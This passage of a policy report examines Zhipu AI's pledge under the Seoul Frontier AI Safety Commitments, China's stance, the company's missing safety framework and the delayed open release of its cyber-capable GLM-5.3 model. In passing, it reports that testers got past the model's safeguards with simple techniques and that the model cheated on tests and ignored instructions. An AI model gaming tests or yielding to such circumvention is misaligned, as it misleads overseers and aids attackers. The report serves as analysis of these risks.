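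Later meetings remove two of these differences. In New Delhi the United States and China both endorsed the text, so an American signature was no obstacle to China's by 2026. In August 2025 ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose 21 members include both countries, met in Incheon, South Korea. APEC (2025) reports that they issued a joint statement on digital technology and AI at a meeting chaired by South Korea's science minister. The science ministry had also co-hosted the ministers' session in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth* (2025) records that China sent a vice minister and the United States sent the head of the White House science office.

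Incheon shows that China could join an AI text outside the UN, with a South Korean host and an American official present. But China had advantages there that it lacked in Seoul. It is a full member of APEC and was due to host the forum in 2026, and the statement was mainly about growth and trusted AI in general.

It is harder to separate the effect of the text's content from that of China's standing among the participants. China was treated as an equal at Paris, New Delhi and Incheon, where the texts were also broad. The Seoul Ministerial Statement set out a more specific plan and left China in the outer circle. Telling which factor mattered would require a specific plan on civil AI from a forum where China was a full participant. The military blueprint comes closest, and China's refusal there suggests that equal treatment alone was not enough. However, governments have reasons to avoid limits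 on their weapons that do not apply to tests of commercial models.

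## Did Zhipu act for itself or with Beijing's consent?

The 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from six countries. The next day, all of those countries' governments except China's endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so Zhipu AI was the only company on the list whose home government did not.

Zhipu may have acted for itself, to improve its reputation abroad, attract customers and investors, and pursue its leaders' interest in safety. Chinese officials may also have known about the pledge and allowed it, or even welcomed it as a way for China to take part without binding the state. Or the pledge and China's non-signature may not conflict, because a company's promise about its own models is different from an agreement among governments.

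Both readings could be true, since a company can have its own reasons to sign and still ask Beijing's permission. Neither Zhipu's statement in the British announcement nor Singer's account of how the organisers approached Chinese companies mentions a ministry, so the evidence for official consent is circumstantial.

### What Zhipu stood to gain

Appearing on the list beside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI was useful to a small start-up that was nearly always raising money. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, counts about 15 funding rounds since Zhipu's founding, worth more than 16 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion), and puts its valuation above 20 billion yuan by September 2024. Its foreign investors included Saudi Aramco and its venture fund, Prosperity7 Ventures, according to the financial news site Caproasia. Such investors might have found a safety pledge reassuring, though there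 is no evidence that any of them asked for one.

Zhipu also had foreign customers to consider. It helped both Chinese companies and foreign companies operating in China build products such as tailored AI assistants, according to OODA Loop's *US targets China's answer to OpenAI with trade blacklisting*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. A multinational's Shanghai office would probably find it easier to justify a Chinese supplier that had made the same promises as OpenAI.

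The evidence for a personal interest in safety is better, because it predates the summit. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, had signed the Beijing scientists' statement on red lines ten weeks earlier, and Zhipu had already announced research on controlling very capable systems. The pledge also required little of Zhipu at first, because the company would choose its own thresholds.

Commercial motives alone do not explain why Zhipu was at first the only Chinese company to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese start-ups, also needed capital and a reputation but joined almost nine months later. Zhang's earlier statements and contacts with foreign scientists set Zhipu apart from them more clearly than its finances did.

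### Zhipu's ties to the state

Zhipu had good reason to keep officials content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to evaluate the security of their services, and Singer and colleagues describe these checks as aimed mainly at politically sensitive output. Zhipu ran a public chatbot, so it needed to stay on good terms with the regulators. Local governments were also among its customers, and OODA Loop mentions chatbots that answered residents' questions about rubbish collection and parking times.

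Zhipu's origins at Tsinghua University brought it closer to official thinking. Singer and colleagues explain that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials, and that academics often carry policy ideas to the country's leaders. They single out Tsinghua for its links to government decision-makers. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed the same Beijing statement as Zhang, heads a research centre there. Zhipu's leaders could easily have found someone to tell them how the foreign ministry might react, but it is unknown whether they asked.

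State-backed funds owned part of Zhipu. DIGITIMES names Beijing Zhongguancun Science City Innovation Development and the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. It also names two Hangzhou funds, but links them to a funding round in March 2025, ten months after the pledge, so their investments are not evidence of who influenced it. The size of the state's holdings in May 2024 is unclear.

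Caproasia names Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, and Liu Debing, its chairman, as the key controlling shareholders when the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Founders' stakes usually shrink with each funding round, so if these two still had control in 2026, they probably also had it in May 2024. If that is so, no state fund could have used its shareholder votes to make Zhipu sign the pledge or to stop it from signing.

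However, Chinese officials can influence companies by means other than shareholding. Singer writes that the country's industry initiatives "typically align closely with government priorities", but this general pattern does not establish what a company must do before making a promise to foreign governments. An executive might have called a contact in a ministry or simply judged what officials would accept, and neither would leave a public record.

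### Did officials know?

The pledge is unlikely to have surprised Beijing. Two foreign governments announced it, with Zhipu's name near the top, the day before a Chinese official joined the ministers' session. Anyone preparing that official's trip would have wanted to know which Chinese organisations were involved. Zhipu, a start-up with government customers, also had little to gain from embarrassing the delegation.

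The state-run China Daily reported the pledge within two days, in Yang's article, and did not criticise Zhipu. Yang quoted a spokesperson for the Pacific Basin Economic Council, a Hong Kong business group, who called the companies' commitments "an excellent starting point" for building trust with governments. The article appeared in the paper's English-language global edition, where a favourable mention of a Chinese company in Seoul served China's image. The coverage is reasonable evidence that nobody in authority was angry about the pledge, but it does not indicate whether anyone had given Zhipu permission to make it.

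Officials may even have welcomed the pledge. Beijing later used organizations that could speak about frontier risks without committing the government. Singer and colleagues describe one of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as having a "deliberately ambiguous governmental status". Zhipu's signature in Seoul could have served the same purpose on a smaller scale.

But if officials had wanted a Chinese presence on the list, they would probably have found more than one company. The organisers had approached several, according to Singer, and Tencent had people at the summit. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would all have carried more weight than a start-up. If officials had told companies to stay away, Zhipu would have taken a serious risk by signing. This best fits a government that gave no general instruction and let each company decide, although officials could also have given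 Zhipu permission privately.

### A company's promise and a government's promise

Zhipu's decision to sign and China's decision not to are easier to reconcile if they had little to do with each other. AGORA, the archive that holds a copy of the company commitments, classes them as a private-sector document that applies mainly to companies. Zhipu promised to assess its own models and set its own thresholds. The ministers planned to develop shared thresholds for countries, and China could have disliked that plan without objecting to what one company did with its own products.

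In other countries, company and government decisions often differ. Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Ministerial Statement, 22 had no company on the original list. American companies remained on the Seoul list when the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. Chinese companies also joined a foreign initiative in Paris, where Geopolitechs reports that Baidu and Lenovo were founding members of a French-launched alliance on sustainable AI, alongside 35 other technology companies.

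Singer observes that Chinese industry has "more explicit government-industry connections" than Western industry. This weakens the American comparison, because outsiders have more reason to wonder who approved a Chinese company's signature. The commitments were also less private than AGORA's label implies. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said in the UK government announcement that the companies had established them "in collaboration with the governments" of South Korea and Britain. Zhipu's pledge was therefore developed with the same two governments that asked ministers to endorse a related text the next day.

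China's non-signature and Zhipu's pledge don't contradict each other if they are treated as separate acts. This reading doesn't settle why Zhipu signed or whether it consulted anyone first, so it is compatible with either of the other two.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Official backing is much easier to trace for the domestic AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies endorsed on 24 December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which launched them, is a close partner of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. The signatories included Zhipu and most of the developers missing from the Seoul list, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent.

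Singer concluded from the similarities between the two texts that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The table combines the comparison with details from Concordia AI.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced them | The British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes |
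| Openness about models' capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | Dedicated safety teams |
| Severe-risk thresholds and what to do on reaching them | The core of the text | Much less emphasis |
| Security | Mainly unreleased model weights | Broader duties covering data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No specific rule | A specific promise of safety measures |
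| Research | Continued investment in managing severe risks | Frontier safety, especially AI agents and robots |
| Follow-up | Each company publishes a safety framework by the Paris summit | CAICT asked for details of implementation by 15 March 2025 |

The state was clearly involved in the Chinese text. Singer considers the industry ministry's backing important because the alliance's work has often come before regulation. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge for the industry. These became a basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore had a practical reason to sign in December that it did not have in May, since the Chinese text might show what the law would later require.

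The treatment of thresholds is the most useful clue to official attitudes. Singer suggests that red lines could look too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it embraced AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had hurt confidence. If so, Zhipu had promised more in Seoul than a ministry-guided alliance was ready to ask of the whole industry. This is consistent with Zhipu acting on its own judgement, but officials might also have tolerated a pledge from one start-up that they did not want from every developer.

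CAICT, a state think tank, did not treat the subject as forbidden, though. According to Concordia AI, by early 2025 it had encouraged the signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk and had referred these Chinese companies to two American examples, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are the kind of safety framework that the Seoul companies had promised to write.

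The companies renewed the Chinese commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, under the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the new version gave slightly more weight to international cooperation and frontier risks, and that DeepSeek was not among the signatories. The article gives no reason. DeepSeek was by then the best-known Chinese developer in the world, and if it could decline to sign a text with official backing, signing was probably not compulsory even in China. Zhipu's freedom to choose in Seoul would then seem less unusual.

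### MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul list

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added four companies to the Seoul list. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, were Chinese. MLex (2025) describes MiniMax as an Alibaba- and Tencent-backed developer of language models and character-based chatbots. Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source models.

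Zhipu joined without a ceremony. The organisers changed the website without an announcement, an approach that Geopolitechs, whose author attended events around the Paris summit, calls "unusually low-profile". MLex noticed the change and asked the British technology ministry about it, but received no reply. The organisers were equally quiet about Nvidia and Magic AI, American companies that joined at the same time, so their silence does not show whether Beijing was uneasy.

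Both Chinese newcomers had signed the domestic commitments six weeks earlier. This order fits a pattern Singer describes, in which China launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before accepting the international one, as it did with the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration. Ten days before the British update, he suggested that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. Zhipu does not fit the pattern, because it signed in Seoul seven months before a domestic version existed.

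The additions suggest at least official tolerance. A Chinese vice premier was about to arrive in Paris, and two start-ups would have been reckless to join a British list that week if they expected trouble for it. But only three of the 17 companies in the domestic scheme had joined the Seoul list by then. All three were start-ups, which gain more from being listed with Google and OpenAI than large groups such as Alibaba or Tencent would. This looks more like companies weighing their own interests than a government campaign.

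### Why later approval does not settle the question

Official policy on AI safety developed quickly between Zhipu's pledge in May 2024 and the Chinese commitments in December. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set policy goals for the next five years, called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. Singer and colleagues call this the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. The state standards committee's framework on AI risks followed in September. An official who would have hesitated to approve a pledge in May could therefore have cited the party's decision as grounds for approving a similar one in December.

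Zhipu's pledge may have made approval easier. By December, officials had watched a Chinese company belong to the Seoul group for seven months without any foreign inspection or public embarrassment. If that experience helped persuade them, their later support resulted from Zhipu's decision and cannot explain it. No direct evidence supports this sequence, but it fits Singer's view that the Seoul text inspired the Chinese one.

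Events closer to the pledge are better evidence, but still not proof. Zhang's public mention of the pledge in Beijing in June 2024, before the Third Plenum had met, suggests that officials had not reprimanded him. They may have agreed to the pledge beforehand, learned of it from the news and not minded, or paid it little attention.

On this evidence, Zhipu most likely had its own reasons to sign and was confident that officials would not object. It may have checked with them first. It is very unlikely that Zhipu signed in defiance of Beijing. It is also very unlikely that Beijing ordered it to sign, given how few companies joined.

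### Washington puts Zhipu on the Entity List

In January 2025, eight months after the Seoul summit, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the government considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list.

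The rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives its grounds in one sentence, which says the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It cites no specific contract, customer or project. Suppliers now need a licence to send Zhipu anything covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse it by default. Geopolitechs says Zhipu also received a "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the controls to more goods made outside the United States, but Zhipu's entry in the published rule has no such footnote.

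A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the list. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has been involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, which is a much lower standard than a court would require.

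The decision is weak evidence about Zhipu's independence. The rule concerns the companies' activities, not who owns or directs them or what they signed in Seoul. A wholly private company that sold useful software to an army could also meet its criteria. Two months later the department also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, so the list covers organisations with quite different relationships to the government.

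Still, Washington did not treat Zhipu's private status or its safety pledge as a reason to keep it off the Entity List. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, spoke of "consequences for supporting the PRC's military modernization" and of incentives for working with the United States. The incentives referred to the department's removal of three Indian nuclear organisations from the list on the same day. If Zhipu joined a pledge with American companies to reassure American officials, the effort failed.

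Some observers went further than the rule. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* presents the listing as a sign that Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government had drawbacks as well as benefits. OpenAI, which competes with Zhipu and so has an interest in criticising it, has also raised concerns about Zhipu's government ties and overseas business. Neither view shows that the government was involved in the Seoul pledge.

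Zhipu immediately said that it "strongly opposes" the decision (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*, Reuters) and that the decision lacked any factual basis. The full statement, translated by Geopolitechs, describes the company's origins at Tsinghua, its models and its public chatbot, but does not discuss military work or the company's relationship with the state. Zhipu said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had its own core technology, and promised to keep competing internationally while "adhering to the highest safety standards". It was still on the Seoul list when Britain added MiniMax and 01.AI three weeks later.

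## How far Zhipu has kept its pledge

Zhipu AI missed the only deadline in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It still had not published one by the summer of 2026. It has done better on some of the undated promises, notably in August 2026, when it held back the weights of a powerful new model for two weeks of safety testing. But without a framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the company uses severe-risk thresholds or what they are.

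### No framework, in 2025 or since

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for safety frameworks from the developers it grades. Its evidence sheet reads "No safety framework publicly found" for the Chinese companies, including Zhipu. The next full edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, found that Zhipu "has no published framework". No later report of one has been found.

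Zhipu has given a partial explanation. In a survey published in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had a plan to keep AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. Zhipu replied that it had one internally, but that its models had not yet reached the level of AGI, "so we prefer not to release the ...".

That answer concerned AGI, not the framework promised in Seoul. It would be a poor excuse for missing the deadline, because the commitments apply to frontier models, which can help someone carry out a cyberattack long before they match humans at everything. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025, reported that Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Seven months later, the institute's reviewers were still asking the company for a full framework and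 a governance structure.

Zhipu does not appear to have claimed that its models were exempt because they fell short of the frontier, and its own marketing would now contradict that claim. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports figures from Zhipu that place its GLM-5.3 model level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of ability.

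The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. With a gap that small, Zhipu could claim the exemption only on the most literal reading of "frontier".

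### How the other signatories did

Most of the companies that signed in Seoul did publish something. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a December 2025 survey by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, names twelve companies with published frameworks. Set against the list of signatories, its count gives this result:

| | Named by METR as having a framework | Not named |
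|---|---|---|
| Original 16 signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Joined by February 2025 | Magic AI, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Zhipu was therefore one of six original signatories without a framework on the list. Companies outside China also failed to publish one: South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had one signatory that published a framework and one that did not. Still, none of the three Chinese signatories is among the twelve companies on the list, while nine of the eleven American signatories are.

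METR was comparing the contents of frameworks rather than checking compliance with the pledge, so its researchers may have overlooked or not counted something published by a company missing from the comparison. The Future of Life Institute independently reached the same conclusion about Zhipu and Mistral in 2026.

The deadline seems to have had only a brief effect. In March, a month after the Paris summit, METR (2025) analysed twelve frameworks, one of them only a draft, from xAI. Nine months later the total was still twelve. Companies that missed the deadline had evidently felt little pressure to catch up.

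Having a framework also doesn't guarantee restraint. xAI argues in its policy that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark reveals. The Future of Life Institute took this to mean that a bad test result might not automatically stop a release. The institute's July 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

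These retreats make it harder to single out Zhipu for backsliding. A company can weaken its framework without breaking the pledge if it explains the change publicly, but having no framework does break it. Critics could also identify the four American companies' retreats because those companies had put their promises in writing, while Zhipu has given critics no text to compare with its conduct.

### What the graders found

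The AI Safety Index is the most detailed outside assessment of Zhipu. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

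Zhipu finished fifth of nine with a D-minus. The table adds each company's position on the Seoul pledge.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
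| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Alibaba never joined the Seoul commitments, yet it scored within a hundredth of a point of Zhipu on the index. The two companies received identical grades in five of the six areas, and Alibaba did slightly better in the sixth, governance and accountability. Participation in the Seoul commitments is itself one of the index's indicators, which should have helped Zhipu a little. If the pledge had made Zhipu noticeably safer than its Chinese rivals, the grades would probably show some difference in its favor.

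Several of the areas roughly match what Zhipu had promised. Zhipu received an F for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers, and another F for governance, where the reviewers found no clear structure and no channel for whistleblowers. It got a D for sharing information. Its best mark was a C-minus for current harms, which covers benchmark safety scores and users' privacy, among other things. The Seoul pledge commits companies to less in this area.

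Zhipu received a D-minus for safety frameworks, although it had none. The reviewers said its rating largely reflected China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". They also criticized Zhipu for leaving existential risk entirely to government guidance, which they said amounted to "complete passivity".

The panel considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with safety research built into its products, some capacity to respond to incidents, and measures against threats from models used inside the company. Zhipu was also one of only five companies to answer the institute's survey.

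Zhipu's score had fallen from 1.12 in December 2025, when it earned a D. The institute had since added two indicators, and most other companies' scores also fell, so the drop is not good evidence that Zhipu became more careless. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its panel includes prominent advocates of that cause, so a company might fairly complain of strict marking. But the seven panelists were not all Western, and included Zeng Yi, the Beijing researcher who welcomed the Seoul pledge in the British announcement.

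The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Zhipu, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have run tests privately.

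The percentage makes Chinese practice look worse than it would if judged by the pledge's terms, because it includes releases from before May 2024 and, given the number of models, must include many that were far from the frontier. The timing of disclosure is more damaging, because results published after a launch cannot help anyone judge beforehand whether the launch is wise.

Chinese state researchers have found weak safeguards too. In November 2025 the think tank CAICT published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. According to Concordia AI's summary of the results, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards. The summary does not break the figures down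 by company, so Zhipu's models may have done better or worse than the rest.

Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests frontier models for severe risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Two days later, Zhipu announced a model that it considered too capable to release immediately.

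### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On Friday 14 August 2026 Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of its latest model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. During those two weeks, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments.

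Zhipu had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled settings. Zhipu reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of how well a model finds known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it came third behind those two among the models Zhipu had tested. The company also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

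Zhipu said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). The same article quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed it was the first time a Chinese lab was "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". The researcher took this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

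The researcher said only that they knew of no earlier case with a public justification. Another Chinese company may have delayed a release for similar reasons without announcing it, but Concordia AI follows these companies as closely as anyone does. The episode is also the closest match in Zhipu's record to the conduct it promised in Seoul. The company identified a dangerous capability before a full release, restricted access while it ran further tests, and told the public why.

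Zhipu released the weights on schedule on the evening of 28 August. According to 凤凰网, Zhipu manager Li Zixuan said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The article gives no findings from that assessment. It is also not known what result would have led Zhipu to extend the delay or cancel the release, which a safety framework should set out in advance. Fixing a release date before running the tests leaves a company little room to act on a bad result.

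Zhipu released GLM-5.3 under the model's own licence, which anyone can accept and which allows commercial use and modification. The licence requires a security review only of organisations with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars that want to offer the model as a service. This might give Zhipu some influence over the largest cloud companies, but the review requirement wouldn't apply to a small criminal group that downloads the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that the company also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software.

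That article contrasts Zhipu's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the most capable models for security work. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which allow either approach.

### What outsiders found after the release

Once the weights were public, foreign institutes and companies could test GLM-5.3 without Zhipu's permission. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already examined the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2. On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, which called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

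On 29 September, Anthropic followed with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete attacks without human help at each step. Anthropic also got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against its own protected models. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shown to only a limited group of defenders that spring.

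Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. Its finding about the model's strength still has ample support. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its own evaluation, published on 30 October, that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports.

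The claim that the safeguards were weak has less independent backing, though it fits an earlier evaluation of GLM-5.2. Reporting on that evaluation in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, The Next Web said the model was only a few months behind its American rivals in ability but far behind them on safety. The claim also fits CAICT's results for Chinese coding models the year before.

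In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions, a finding Pogorelec (2026) put in the headline of *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Breaking the rules of a test does not necessarily mean that people cannot control a model, and American models have done similar things. But a company would want to measure this kind of behaviour before release, while Zhipu's public case for the delay was about hackers misusing the model.

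Nobody can say whether GLM-5.3 crossed a severe-risk threshold, because Zhipu has not published one. Its decision to delay suggests that someone at the company had in mind a level of cyber ability that would make a normal release unacceptable. If so, they decided after two weeks of work that the remaining risk was tolerable. A month later, a competitor reported that it had easily got past the safeguards.

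### Security through openness

Zhipu's leaders defend open release on principle. In an internal memo in July 2026, co-founder Tang Jie argued that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible rather than in the hands of a select few. He wrote that real safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) describes this as the reverse of the usual security argument.

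Zhipu wrote that a world with open attack surfaces also needs "an open shield," and the argument has merit. Attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix as many as they can, often on small budgets. A capable model that anyone can run at no charge helps the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and Zhipu offered to scan their code for bugs with a GLM model. Open models can also help when closed ones refuse. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked the work.

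Tang can also point to the autumn's test results as evidence that openness makes oversight possible. Researchers in at least two countries examined GLM-5.3 within about two months of its release and published their findings, including some that embarrassed the company. Outsiders can test a closed model too, but they usually depend on its developer for access.

If testers find a serious weakness in a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can patch the model, restrict access or switch it off. Nobody can do this to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open models, says that once developers have released such models "they cannot be contained", and that others can retrain them to get around the built-in safeguards. It proposes release in tiers rather than keeping all models closed, with open weights only where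 there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively.

When Zhipu announced the delay, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release. Two of the three protections it described, screening requests and monitoring the model's work, normally run on the developer's own systems, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. The third, training the model to refuse some requests, changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it.

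The Seoul pledge is harder for an open developer to keep than for a closed one. It includes a promise to stop if risks become intolerable, but with an open model, stopping is effective only before the weights are released. Zhipu would therefore have to test more thoroughly before release than its closed competitors, and judge how the model would behave with its safeguards removed. In 2026, however, the most revealing published tests came between three and nine weeks after the weights were released.

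A defender of Zhipu could answer that a longer delay would have achieved little, because if open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, another developer would soon have released something comparable. But a few months can matter to people repairing software. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's restricted programme for defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. They also accept that open models with these abilities help defenders. The two companies agree on that narrow point but disagree about how long defenders should have the tools to themselves.

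### Did the signature change anything?

Of Zhipu's actions, the delay of GLM-5.3 is the most likely to have resulted from the pledge. But it came 27 months after Seoul, and Axios's report on the announcement mentions no connection with the commitments. Zhipu also had other reasons to be careful by then.

Zhipu's strategy depended on open release, so it had every reason to show the Chinese government that it could manage the risks itself. Popa notes that in July 2026 Reuters had reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. Beijing had so far been permissive. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of GLM-5.2 and two rival models that officials did not see open distribution as an unacceptable risk, and points out that such models win China influence and goodwill abroad. A serious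 incident traced to GLM-5.3 could have quickly changed officials' minds. Zhipu also had reason to reassure the Trump administration, which appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models.

Pressure from investors mostly worked against the pledge. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu's share price rose twelvefold between its stock market debut in January and mid-July, and that enthusiasm for GLM-5.2, an open model, briefly lifted the company's value above one trillion Hong Kong dollars (about 128 billion US dollars). By 13 July its value had fallen to 730 billion Hong Kong dollars. Tang Jie told staff that weekend that the company would spend two years on frontier research and would not chase quick profits from applications. This may have freed Zhipu from some commercial pressure, but it also committed the company to building more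 capable models as fast as it could. In these circumstances, a two-week delay did little harm, but a six-month delay would have lost Zhipu its lead among open models.

Other Chinese developers moved in a similar direction without signing anything in Seoul. Concordia AI's newsletters for October 2026 report that Moonshot had introduced curbs on offensive cyber use of its Kimi models and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. This makes it more likely that rising capabilities and official attention drove the change across the industry. The near-identical grades of Zhipu and Alibaba, and the absence of any framework from MiniMax or 01.AI, also support this explanation.

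Joining an international group of signatories may have strengthened Zhipu's habit of answering foreign surveys and explaining itself in public, which it does more than its Chinese rivals. But its chief executive was already signing statements with foreign scientists before Seoul, and it is at least as likely that Zhipu signed because it was unusually open to foreign scrutiny as that signing made it so. Zhipu did not publish a framework with thresholds, the only part of the pledge not already required by Chinese law or the market.
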